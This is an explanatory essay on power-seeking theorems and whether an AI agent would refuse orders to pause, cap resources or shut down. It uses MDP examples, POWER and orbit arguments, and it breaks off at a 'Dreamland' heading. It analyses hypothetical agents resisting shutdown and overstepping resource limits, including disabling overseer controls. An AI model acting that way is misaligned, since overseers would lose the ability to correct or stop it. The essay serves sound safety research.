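# Power-seeking theorems and whether an AI would resist an order to stop using resources

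## What the theorems claim and what it means to halt an AI's resource use

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that choose actions to reach a goal. Several show that, for most goals, the best course of action keeps the agent's options open. Some of the researchers who proved these results infer that capable AI systems would resist shutdown and accumulate resources. The inference matters because a common answer to worries about dangerous AI is that someone could switch it off.

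Suppose a laboratory puts an AI agent in charge of a year-long simulation project. The agent has a budget and rents computing time whenever more simulations would speed the work. In the fourth month, its overseer orders it to stop renting it. An order to stop acquiring or spending resources is a halt instruction. The agent can obey or refuse. It can refuse by ignoring the order or by keeping it from taking effect, for instance by paying for a year of computing time before the overseer intervenes. Does a theorem imply that the agent will refuse?

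The power-seeking theorems do not show, without further premises, that an AI would resist an order to stop using resources. The best-known work of this kind is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which later papers usually cite by its 2021 version. It cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power, and it offers the accumulation of resources only as a conjecture. Its proofs concern idealised agents in a mathematical model, and anyone who wants to apply them to the order about computing time has to supply the premises that connect the two.

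### Means that serve almost any end

The idea predates the mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. The goal doesn't mention computers, but they are useful for achieving it, as they would be for many other goals.

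Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources. His later summary, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), illustrates self-protection with a chess program. A program that is off plays no chess, so a program whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow a better outcome.

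The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. The thesis holds that attaining some instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one such goal. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do something for it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival.

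Bostrom also argues that even an agent with a limited goal could have a use for extra resources. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use them to keep checking its count, as long as checking had no relevant downside and nothing better was available. But he notes that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may find that getting more isn't worth the effort, and that competitors may already hold what is available. An agent that rents computing time on a fixed budget has a reason to buy another hour only if the hour would add more to its project than the money would add elsewhere.

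### From "this would help" to "the agent will do this"

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis, which presents the first as implying the second. The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain means would help achieve a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

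To bridge the gap, Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals and to act accordingly. That answers doubts about whether the agent would notice the opportunity. Thorstad instead questions whether an agent that noticed it would take it, since the bank robber knows what the money could buy and is still reluctant to steal it.

A defender of the thesis can reply by counting everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, as a single goal. The agent then does whatever serves that goal best. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the defender must now show that self-preservation serves the agent's entire set of goals, which may include respect for what people want. In the laboratory, more computing time would clearly help the simulations, but whether the agent buys it despite an order depends on what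 else it is trying to achieve and how much weight that has.

Agents that sometimes pursue a means need not pursue it regardless of the consequences. Thorstad stresses that arguments for catastrophe need the much stronger claim that agents will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The claim that an AI would refuse to stop buying computing time is weaker than that, but supporting it still requires more than showing that computers are generally useful.

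### The mathematical setting

Alexander Turner described how he came to the formal question in an interview with the podcast AXRP. An agent's ability to do one thing often goes together with its ability to do another. For example, death ends both, and something that makes the agent faster probably improves both. Turner wanted to find out what about the structure of the world makes this so.

The usual setting for an answer is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A very small one can represent the simulation project. It has four states:

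- *small*: the project runs on the computing time it already has. The agent can carry on, start a purchase or shut down.
- *purchase*: one step of negotiating and installing, which leads to *large*.
- *large*: the project runs on more computing time. The agent can carry on or let the contract lapse, which leads back to *small*.
- *off*: the agent has shut down, and every action leads back to *off*.

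A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, such as *off*. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. In this example, *small* earns 1 per step, *large* earns 2, and the other two states earn nothing. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much late reward counts relative to early reward when we compare policies. Reward one step later counts γ times as much, reward two steps later γ² times, and so on. From the step after the decision, carrying on in *small* earns γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). A purchase earns nothing for one step and 2 per step after that, for a total of 2γ²/(1−γ). The purchase is better exactly when γ exceeds ½. We can also let γ approach 1 and compare only average reward, the reward per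 step over an unlimited future. A temporary loss such as the *purchase* step then has no effect. The results below for the three courses include the 1 that the agent earns in *small* at the start.

| Course from *small* | Total reward, γ = 0.4 | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1.67 | 10 | 1 |
| Buy, then stay in *large* | 1.53 | 17.2 | 2 |
| Shut down | 1 | 1 | 0 |

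So the impatient agent (γ = 0.4) would not buy the computing time even without an order, while the patient agent's optimal policy is to buy it. If the overseer has told the patient agent to stay in *small*, and nothing in the model penalizes disobedience, the optimal policy is to refuse.

This setting closes Thorstad's gap between helping and doing only by assumption. An agent with an optimal policy takes whatever earns the most reward, so anything that might hold it back must appear in the states and their rewards. The rewards above are also arbitrary. If *off* earns 3 instead of 0, shutdown is the best choice at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues avoid picking one set of numbers by asking what is optimal for most ways of distributing the same rewards over the states.

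### Four kinds of halt

The order "stop buying computing time" can mean several things, and an agent's goal may give it a strong reason to resist one of them but little reason to resist another.

A temporary pause suspends the purchases, or the whole project, and later lets the agent resume where it was. If the agent earns nothing for ten steps, all later reward arrives ten steps late and is worth γ¹⁰ of what it was, or about 35 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 90 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing from the delay. If the project has a fixed deadline, however, the pause leaves the agent fewer steps to work on it.

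A cap on resources lets the agent keep running but forbids it to hold more than a set amount. In the four-state model, a cap keeps the agent in the *small* state. Bostrom's argument from self-preservation does not apply, because the agent survives. Only his argument about resources applies, within the limits he puts on it.

Redirection moves the agent and its computing time to another task. Bostrom holds that agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change, since an agent that no longer has a goal is less likely to achieve it. He says this applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the agent ran the simulations as a subgoal of doing what the laboratory wants, a new assignment doesn't interfere with its final goal. If the simulations were its final goal, redirection may be nearly as bad for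 that goal as shutdown.

Permanent shutdown ends all of the agent's activity, and it is the only one of the four that the best-known theorems model. Turner and colleagues represent it as a terminal state. They also note that their result concerns where an agent ends up, not every state it passes through, so a robot may well idle for a while in the middle of a room even if most reward functions make it suboptimal to stay there forever. A pause is more like this idling than like the terminal state.

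Older work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's acceptance of correction by its developers, covered more than shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tolerate attempts to "alter or turn them off", as quoted by Thorstad, and "alter" plainly includes redirection. The later formal work he discusses covers only shutdown. An order to stop buying computing time is most naturally understood as a cap or a pause, so applying the theorems to it requires an extra argument.

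### The main results

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued in 2016 that an agent that maximises a utility function will generally seize resources it can obtain without a lasting loss, even from parts of the world whose condition is irrelevant to its goal. Their model includes an action called HALT, but it marks the end of every plan and involves no overseer. Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, when the agent maximises average reward over time, to avoid shutdown.

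In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended this line of work from optimal policies to retargetable decision procedures, meaning that permuting their parameters can move their choice from one set of outcomes to another. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered trained agents. As Thorstad reconstructs their result, if an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its behaviour in training, then one can construct new situations in which it will very probably avoid shutdown. Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem does not rely on counting goals. On Thorstad's account, it shows that an agent whose preferences and choices meet six conditions will reliably prevent a shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself when it has the opposite preference.

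These five results are only partly independent evidence. Thorstad notes that the 2022 and 2023 papers build on the model of Turner and colleagues, so an objection to that model may apply to them too, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from different assumptions.

### Questions to put to a theorem

Anyone who wants to know what one of these results implies about a particular halt instruction can put the following questions to it, in this order:

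1. Does refusing leave more options open than obeying, and what counts as an option?
2. Which halt does the model represent: a pause, a cap, a redirection or a permanent shutdown?
3. Does the conclusion concern resources, or only survival and open options?
4. What decision rule does the proof assume, and does the AI system in question follow it?
5. Which goals is the system likely to have, as opposed to those it could conceivably have?
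6. Does the model include the instruction itself, so that the order can change what the agent believes and obedience can count for something in its goal?
7. Do trained AI systems behave as the theorem would lead one to expect when someone tells them to stop?

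## Counting the options that obeying and refusing leave open

Suppose an agent has received a halt instruction and can bring about one of three final outcomes. It can obey and halt, or it can refuse and end up in outcome A or outcome B. Its reward function gives 10 to halting, 5 to A and 0 to B, so the optimal choice is to halt. Now keep the three numbers and change which outcome gets which:

| Halt | A | B | Optimal choice |
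|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Obey |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Obey |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Refuse, for A |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Refuse, for A |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Refuse, for B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Refuse, for B |

Obeying is optimal in two of the six assignments, and refusing is optimal in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same split, because refusing leads to two of the three possible outcomes. If refusing led to 99 possible outcomes instead of two, obeying would be optimal in one assignment out of a hundred.

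Turner and colleagues proved theorems about MDPs using this kind of count. In an MDP, the agent reaches outcomes along paths of different lengths and collects rewards on the way, so the count requires an exact definition of an option and a rule for comparing two sets of options.

### Options as patterns of visits

For Turner and colleagues, an option is a pattern of visits to states. If an agent follows a policy π from a state s, its visit distribution is

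f(γ) = Σ γᵗ E[e(sₜ)], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here e(sₜ) is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step t and a 0 for every other state, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment. The result lists the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted by γ. Multiplying each number by that state's reward and adding the products gives the policy's total reward.

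In the simulation project, an agent with γ = 0.9 that starts in *small*, buys computing time and stays in *large* has a visit distribution of 1 for *small*, 0.9 for *purchase*, 8.1 for *large* and 0 for *off*. Multiplying each value by the reward for that state and adding the results gives the 17.2 in the earlier table. The visits don't depend on the rewards, so we can list an agent's options before knowing its goal.

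The paper's main example is a slightly larger environment with eight states. From *start*, the agent can shut down, go left or go right, and it can never return.

- Shutting down leads to *off*, a terminal state.
- Going right leads to an entrance and from there to R1 or R2. In either of these states the agent can stay or move to the other.
- Going left leads to an entrance and from there to L1 or L2. The agent can stay in L1 but not in L2, from which it must go back to L1.

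Shutting down leaves one visit distribution available, going left leaves four and going right leaves six. The paper calls a visit distribution non-dominated if it is the single best one for at least one reward function and discount rate. Most of these distributions fail this test. In the right-hand room, for instance, moving back and forth between R1 and R2 never beats staying in the better of the two. Only two distributions on the right are non-dominated (go straight to R1 and stay, or go straight to R2 and stay), as are two on the left (stay in L1, or alternate between the two states beginning with L2).

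The right-hand room is the better place to be, even though both rooms have the same number of useful options, because an agent that likes R2 can stay there, whereas one that likes L2 can be there only every other step. The theorems account for this difference because they depend on whether one set of options contains a relabelled version of another, regardless of how many options each set has.

### POWER

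To measure how well placed an agent is in a given state, Turner and colleagues average over goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the optimal value at s, meaning the most total reward that any policy can earn from there, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average E now runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1−γ)/γ converts a discounted total into an amount per step, so that the quantity doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

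Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In *off* the agent earns the same reward x at every step, so V* is x/(1−γ). Subtracting x and multiplying by the factor leaves x, which averages ½. In R1 or R2 the agent can spend every later step in the better of the two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages ⅔. So at every discount rate, the POWER of *off* is ½ and the POWER of the right-hand room is ⅔. From L1 the agent can earn the better of the two rewards on its first step, but it is back in L1 on its second and keeps alternating. The POWER of L1 is therefore (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.9 this is about 0.59, between the other two.

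Agents with many different goals could do well from a state with high POWER. No agent in the model has POWER itself as a goal. POWER also depends on the distribution of goals. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only *off*, then *off* has the highest POWER.

The action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In a counterexample in the paper's appendix, with uniform rewards and γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ but is optimal with probability only ⅓, while another leads to a state with a POWER of ⅔ and is optimal with probability ⅔. POWER is an average, so a few goals for which a state is excellent can raise it, even if going through that state is not optimal for most goals. Whether an agent obeys a halt instruction depends on which action is optimal for its own goal. The figures of ½ and ⅔ do not determine that, and the paper proves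 separate results about optimal actions.

### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

A state permutation reassigns the rewards among the states, as the table at the start of this section does for three outcomes. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that these permutations can produce from it. The orbit of (10, 5, 0) has six members, but the orbit of (10, 10, 0) has only three because swapping the two tens changes nothing.

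Turner and colleagues compare two actions by counting the members of an orbit for which each action is optimal, leaving out members for which both or neither are optimal. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true of at least as many members as its opposite. In the orbit of (10, 10, 0), obeying and refusing are tied for two members and refusing is optimal for the third, so the count is one to zero in favor of refusing. If all three outcomes earn the same reward, the orbit has only one member and the actions are tied for it, so the count is zero to zero, which still satisfies the definition.

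"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, since it guarantees only half of the decided cases in each orbit and allows ties. But the guarantee covers every orbit, so choosing unusual reward values does not avoid it. The reward function (10, 5, 0) makes halting optimal. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the other members of the same orbit. The theorem does not establish how likely those members are to be an agent's real goal, and the paper notes that some may be likelier than others.

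The definition also covers uncertainty about the goal. One can permute an entire probability distribution over reward functions in the same way and count the permuted distributions under which one action is more likely to be optimal than the other. If the distribution treats all states alike, as the independent uniform rewards do, permuting it changes nothing, so its orbit has a single member. A "most" claim then means only that one action is at least as likely as the other to be optimal.

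### The proof by swapping

One set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if a permutation of the states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. The permutation must be an involution, meaning that it swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone. In the eight-state environment, swapping the two entrances, L1 with R1, and L2 with R2 turns every visit distribution possible on the left into one possible on the right. The left doesn't contain a copy of the right, because nothing on the left corresponds to staying in R2.

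Now take any reward function for which going left is better than going right, and swap the rewards of the two rooms. Write V(left) and V(right) for the best totals before the swap and V′(left) and V′(right) for the best totals after it. Then

V′(right) ≥ V(left) > V(right) ≥ V′(left).

The first inequality holds because the right-hand room now has the rewards that were on the left, and the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. The second is the assumption. The third holds because the left-hand room now has the rewards that were on the right, and the agent could have done on the right anything it can do on the left. So going right is better after the swap.

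Each vote for left therefore has a partner vote for right. Two different votes for left can't share a partner, because swapping again recovers the original vote, so left can never have more votes than right.

Going right can be optimal for both reward functions in a pair. For example, if R2 has a reward of 3, L1 has a reward of 2 and every other state has 0, the agent can average 3 per step on the right by staying in R2, compared with 2 in L1. After the swap, L2 has a reward of 3 and R1 has a reward of 2. Right is still better, because the agent can average 2 per step there but only 1.5 on the left, by alternating between L1 and L2.

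Proposition 6.9 of the paper states the general result. Suppose that from a state s the agent can take action a or action a′, and that the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′. Two conclusions follow for most reward functions, each with a condition of its own:

- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′.
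- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent one) at s, then a is optimal at least as often as a′.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The opposite claims are false for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1 if the copy also leaves out an option that is available after a and non-dominated at s. The result is then not just a tie in every case. In the example, the omitted option is staying in R2.

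The paper applies the same reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase right away strictly reduces what the robot can do afterwards, which suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it.

### Why the shutdown result needs average reward

Proposition 6.9 applies to comparisons between the two rooms, but not to comparisons between a room and shutdown. An agent that shuts down is in *off* one step after *start* and stays there, whereas an agent that enters a room has to pass through an entrance before it can settle, so no relabelling of states turns the first pattern into the second. When every step counts, a copy has to match the other path step by step. Few environments are that symmetrical, and irregular randomness makes an exact match even harder.

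Thorstad, in a simplified account of the model, concludes from this result that going left and going right both beat shutdown for most reward functions at any discount rate. A small count shows that this is too strong. Take a reward function that gives −1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six. Its orbit has 28 members, one for each pair of states. Compare shutting down with going right, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1:

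- In seven members, shutting down is optimal and going right isn't. Six of them have a −1 on the right-hand entrance and the other −1 anywhere except *off*. The seventh has them on R1 and R2.
- In six members, going right is optimal and shutting down isn't. These have a −1 on *off* and the other −1 anywhere except the right-hand entrance.

Shutdown is optimal for more reward functions in this orbit than going right is, by seven to six, because the agent can reach it without passing through an entrance that may have a low reward. When only average reward counts, the single step at the entrance no longer matters, and going right is optimal more often, by seven to one.

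The paper's results about shutdown therefore use average reward. They replace visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles in R2 has a share of 1 there, and one that alternates between L1 and L2 has a share of ½ in each. The agent's route to these states doesn't affect the distribution, so one set can much more easily contain a copy of another. To match *off* with a place in the right-hand room, we exchange *off* and R1.

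Theorem 6.13 concerns two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from s, call them D and D′. It requires that

- D contains a copy of D′, and
- the states that appear in D or D′ do not appear in any other recurrent state distribution that is the single best one for some reward function.

Then for most reward functions, an average-optimal policy (one that earns the highest average reward) ends up in D at least as often as in D′. The second condition ensures that the swap doesn't affect any third alternative. In the example, D is everything the agent can settle into on the right, and D′ is *off* alone. Both conditions hold, so going right earns a higher average reward than shutdown for most reward functions.

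Corollary 6.14 is simpler to apply. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can choose to stay forever, such as *off*, L1, R1 or R2. If the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles with certainty, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else. If the agent can also reach a third, the opposite claim fails. The simulation project meets the condition with *small*, *large* and *off*.

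With independent uniform rewards, we can work out how often shutdown is best in the eight-state environment. Let x be the reward of *off*. Shutdown is average-optimal when nothing in either room does better:

1. R1 and R2 are both below x with probability x².
2. L1, and the average of L1 and L2, are both below x with probability 3x²/2 if x is at most ½, and 2x − ½ − x²/2 if x is larger.
3. Multiplying the two probabilities and integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives 3/320 + 217/960 = 113/480, or about 23.5 per cent.

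R1 and R2 each have the same chance as *off*, since each is a single state in which the agent can stay, so going right is average-optimal with probability 47.1 per cent. Going left is average-optimal with probability 29.4 per cent. An agent with γ close to 0 considers only the next state. It is equally likely to prefer *off*, the left entrance or the right entrance, so shutdown is optimal for a third of its possible goals.

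In the simulation project, the alternatives to *off* are staying in *small*, staying in *large*, and an endless cycle of buying computing time and letting the contract lapse. The same kind of calculation gives shutdown a chance of 23/72, or about 32 per cent. Both figures are well below half but not negligible, and they fall as an environment offers more states or cycles where the agent can remain.

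Real agents may be patient but still care about delay, and the paper proves less about them. If an action leads to strictly more POWER when γ is 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave to future work the link between average reward and which action is optimal when γ is near 1. For a single reward function, the link is straightforward. If shutdown has a strictly lower average reward than some alternative, a sufficiently patient agent will avoid it. How patient the agent must be depends on the rewards, as it did for the purchase of computing time.

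### From ending up elsewhere to avoiding shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies equally to every 1-cycle. In the simulation project, it implies that most reward functions make it average-optimal not to settle in *off*, and the same holds for *large*. But the agent can't leave *off*, while it can pass through *large* and settle somewhere else. An agent whose best long-run course lies outside *off* must therefore never enter it.

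The paper's illustration is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement and drop the usual score, so that a reward function may assign any number to any screen. In the situation they consider, a ghost is immediately to the player's left. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Going left leads to a terminal state, the "game over" screen.
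2. The player can reach thousands of other recurrent state distributions, many of them 1-cycles, but none of them by going left.
3. By Corollary 6.14, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up in something other than this one terminal state.
4. So for most reward functions, an average-optimal policy does not go left.

Hardly any of these reward functions resemble the real score. The tendency to stay alive comes from the layout of the game, not from points the designers award for survival.

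How much this proves about death depends on how the model represents the "game over" screen. The paper assumes that the screen shows the final position of the player and the ghosts, so dying in another corner of the maze leads to a different terminal state, which counts among the thousands of alternatives. The result is then that the player tends not to die at this moment in this way; many reward functions may still make it optimal to die later. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a plain-language companion post to an earlier version of the paper, assumes one generic "game over" screen instead. All deaths then lead to the same state, so avoiding that state means surviving. According to the post, a simplified form of the theorem, which requires two actions to lead to separate sets of final states, doesn't cover this case, because "you could die now, or you could die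 later".

Modeling shutdown involves the same choice. If we represent every way of switching an agent off by one terminal state, the corollary implies a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether. If the model has a separate terminal state for each time and place at which the agent might be off, the corollary implies only a tendency to avoid shutting down now, and shutting down later is one of the alternatives that outnumber shutting down now.

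The companion post uses tic-tac-toe to show how large the effect can be. The agent plays against a fixed opponent and stays in the final position forever once a game ends. In one position, five of its six moves end the game at once, and the sixth lets it reach any of five other final positions. If rewards are independent and uniform and the agent cares enough about the future, each of the ten final positions is equally likely to be the best. The move that continues the game is therefore optimal for 50 per cent of goals, and each of the other moves for 10 per cent. But if the five moves that end the game are grouped as one option, that option is also optimal for 50 per cent of goals. The advantage of continuing over any particular ending therefore comes partly from how finely the model divides the endings.

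Theorem 6.13 concerns only where an agent ends up, so applying it to a choice without a terminal state takes more care. Turner and colleagues suggest looking for a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent state distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. They consider such forks reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. An action that the agent can fully undo doesn't create a fork, since the agent can reach the same long-run outcomes either way.

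### What the paper proves and what it infers

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues consider a hypothetical real-world agent that maximises average reward. They warn that its designers might not be able to deactivate it if it misbehaves, since such agents would generally prevent their own deactivation "if physically possible".

A theorem supports part of this. In a finite MDP where shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can reach other 1-cycles, most reward functions make it average-optimal never to enter the shutdown state.

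Extending the result to designers and deactivation is an interpretation. In the eight-state environment, the agent goes to *off* if it chooses to, and nobody else in the model is trying to put it there. A model of an agent that stops its overseers must include states in which they are about to switch it off and an action that prevents it. The words "if physically possible" refer to whether that action exists. If it exists and leads to enough other outcomes in which the agent could settle, the theorem applies to the choice between using it and letting shutdown happen. If the overseers control the power supply and the agent can do nothing about it, every action leads to *off* and counting options gives the agent no reason to refuse.

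The word "generally" is also stronger than the proof supports, since the theorem guarantees only at least half of the decided cases in each orbit. In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further and writes that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", on the grounds that most agent goals conflict with ours. "Very probably" requires a majority much larger than half, which the 2021 theorems do not guarantee. The counts above show that such a majority can occur when refusing leads to many more outcomes than obeying, and a later chapter of the dissertation proves lower bounds that rise with the amount of power at stake. "Very probably" also requires a reason to treat a count of permutations as a probability. The 2021 theorems do not provide one, and whether one exists depends on how the agent came by its goal.

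Turner and colleagues acknowledge this second gap. They argue that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal under the conditions of their theorems. But designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so there is prior information. They reply that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, though the theorems do not establish how hard it is.

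The companion post's author later became much more sceptical about its relevance, and added a note in May 2023 calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training. The author still accepts the counting argument but disputes its application to trained systems.

The shutdown result also depends on an agent never being able to leave *off*. An agent that obeys the order to stop renting computing time stays in *small*, which it could leave if the overseer lifted the order.

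## Choosing how to model the halt

A terminal state suits a permanent shutdown, but it is a poor model of a temporary order such as "stop renting computing time until Monday". The modeller has to decide how long the halt lasts, what the agent can still do during it, how many states it includes, and whether the agent's goal concerns single states or whole sequences of events. Each decision can change how many reward functions favour refusing, even if the theorem stays the same.

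### A pause with a fixed end

Corollary 6.14 gives no reason to expect an agent to refuse a pause if the agent is certain to resume where it left off, because it can still end up anywhere it could have before the pause.

Turner and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a reversible halt can matter. Their Proposition 5.5 concerns two states, s and s′, between which the agent can move in one step in either direction with certainty. If every reward lies between b and c, then

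|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

To see why, suppose s is the better of the two. An agent in s′ can spend one step moving to s and then do whatever it would have done there, so

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ · POWER(s, γ).

POWER can't exceed the highest reward, c, and the bound follows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 0.01. By contrast, the POWER of *off* and the right-hand room in the eight-state environment differs by ⅙ at every discount rate.

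The same reasoning works for a longer pause and a single goal. Let v be the agent's normalised value if it keeps running, meaning its best discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ. Suppose it earns x per step while halted. The first k steps carry a combined weight of 1 − γᵏ and all later steps carry the rest, so a pause of k steps followed by a return is worth

(1 − γᵏ)x + γᵏv.

Refusing is worth v. The gain from refusing is therefore

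(1 − γᵏ)(v − x).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gain from refusing a k-step pause is at most 1 − γᵏ. For a ten-step pause, this bound is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 at γ = 0.999. If the agent maximizes average reward instead, the gain is zero for every reward function, so obeying and refusing are tied in every orbit.

For a permanent shutdown, k goes to infinity, γᵏ goes to 0, and the gain from refusing is v − x. This differs from the gain for a pause only by a positive factor. So if γ is below 1 and refusing carries no penalty, the reward functions that favour refusing a permanent shutdown are exactly those that favour refusing a single-step pause. An orbit count depends only on whether the agent gains by refusing, regardless of how much.

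How much an agent would lose by halting matters once refusing also lowers its value. If refusing lowers normalised value by 0.1, no agent with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 gains by refusing a ten-step pause, though many would still gain by refusing a permanent shutdown. Refusing may lower value simply because it takes time. An agent that needs ten steps to disable the overseer's controls gains nothing by doing so to avoid a ten-step pause, unless it earns more reward during those steps than it would while halted.

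Patience alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept a pause. Turner and colleagues show that, for any reward function and discount rate, one can construct another reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount rate. So for every impatient agent that refuses a pause, there is a patient agent with different rewards that behaves identically. The bound still applies to the patient agent, so its gain from refusing is small relative to the range of its rewards. But even with a small gain, refusing is optimal unless it causes larger losses.

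### When the overseer may never lift the pause

In practice the overseer usually decides when a pause ends, and may decide never to end it. Proposition 5.5 doesn't cover this case, because it requires that the agent is certain to be able to return from the pause.

Let T be the length of the pause, which may be random and may be infinite. The gain from refusing is then

(1 − E[γᵀ])(v − x),

where γᵀ counts as 0 if the pause never ends. Take the ten-step pause at γ = 0.99 and suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the overseer forgets about it for good. The factor in front of v − x rises from about 0.10 to 0.14. If the pause has no set length and the overseer lifts it with a probability of 1 in 100 at each step, the factor is about 0.50, so the pause costs the agent half as much as a shutdown would.

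An agent that maximises average reward responds more abruptly. If the pause is certain to end, the agent loses nothing by complying, even if the pause lasts a thousand years. If there is a probability q that the pause never ends, the gain from refusing is q(v − x). This is positive for exactly the reward functions that favour refusing a permanent shutdown, even if q is one in a million. The response is abrupt because of two idealised assumptions, that the agent ignores any finite delay and that it acts on any gain, however small.

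A one-off penalty for refusing doesn't deter this agent, because a single loss doesn't affect the average. A lasting penalty does if it exceeds q(v − x) per step. An overseer who can't impose a lasting penalty can still lower q by making it more credible that the pause will end. A lower q reduces both the gain from refusing and the lasting penalty needed to outweigh it, but the orbit count doesn't change until q reaches zero.

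### A cap on resources

An agent under a resource cap keeps working. If it breaches the cap, it can still do everything it could have done while obeying, since it can leave the extra resources unused. So in a model where nothing else depends on obedience, breaching the cap is at least as good as obeying it for every reward function, and proving this doesn't require a permutation argument. How often breaching is strictly better remains an open question.

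Suppose an agent could settle into any of eight outcomes, each equally likely to be the best for its goal, but can reach only two of them if it obeys the cap. In six cases out of eight, the best outcome requires exceeding the cap, so refusing is the only optimal choice. In the other two, the agent can reach its best outcome either way, so obeying and refusing are tied. Obeying is never the only optimal choice, but any lasting disadvantage to refusing breaks the ties in favor of obeying.

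The gain from breaching the cap is larger when the cap is tighter. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of eight outcomes is worth 8/9 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3, so breaching a cap that allows only two outcomes gains 0.22 on average. If the cap allows seven of the eight outcomes, breaching it is the only optimal choice in one case out of eight, and the average gain is 1/72, or about 0.014.

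The simulation project shows how much the kind of halt matters within one model. Suppose that a halted project waits in *off* and the overseer can restart it in *small*, while an agent that refuses can settle in any state, including *off*. The results below assume independent uniform rewards and use average reward as the criterion. All remaining cases are ties.

| Halt instruction | Where an obedient agent can settle | Refusing is the only optimal course |
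|---|---|---|
| Pause that is certain to end | Anywhere | 0% |
| Cap that rules out *purchase* and *large* | *small* or *off* | 38% |
| Pause that may never end | Anywhere if restarted, otherwise *off* | 68% |
| Permanent shutdown | *off* | 68% |

The figure for the cap compares obeying it forever with breaching it. But an agent that obeys today can often still buy computing time tomorrow. In that case, obeying today delays the purchase by one step, which lowers normalised value by at most 1 − γ and leaves average reward unchanged. In the model, an agent that maximises average reward therefore has a reason to refuse today only if waiting would close off the opportunity, for example because the overseer is about to cancel the agent's account with the computing provider.

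### Dreamland

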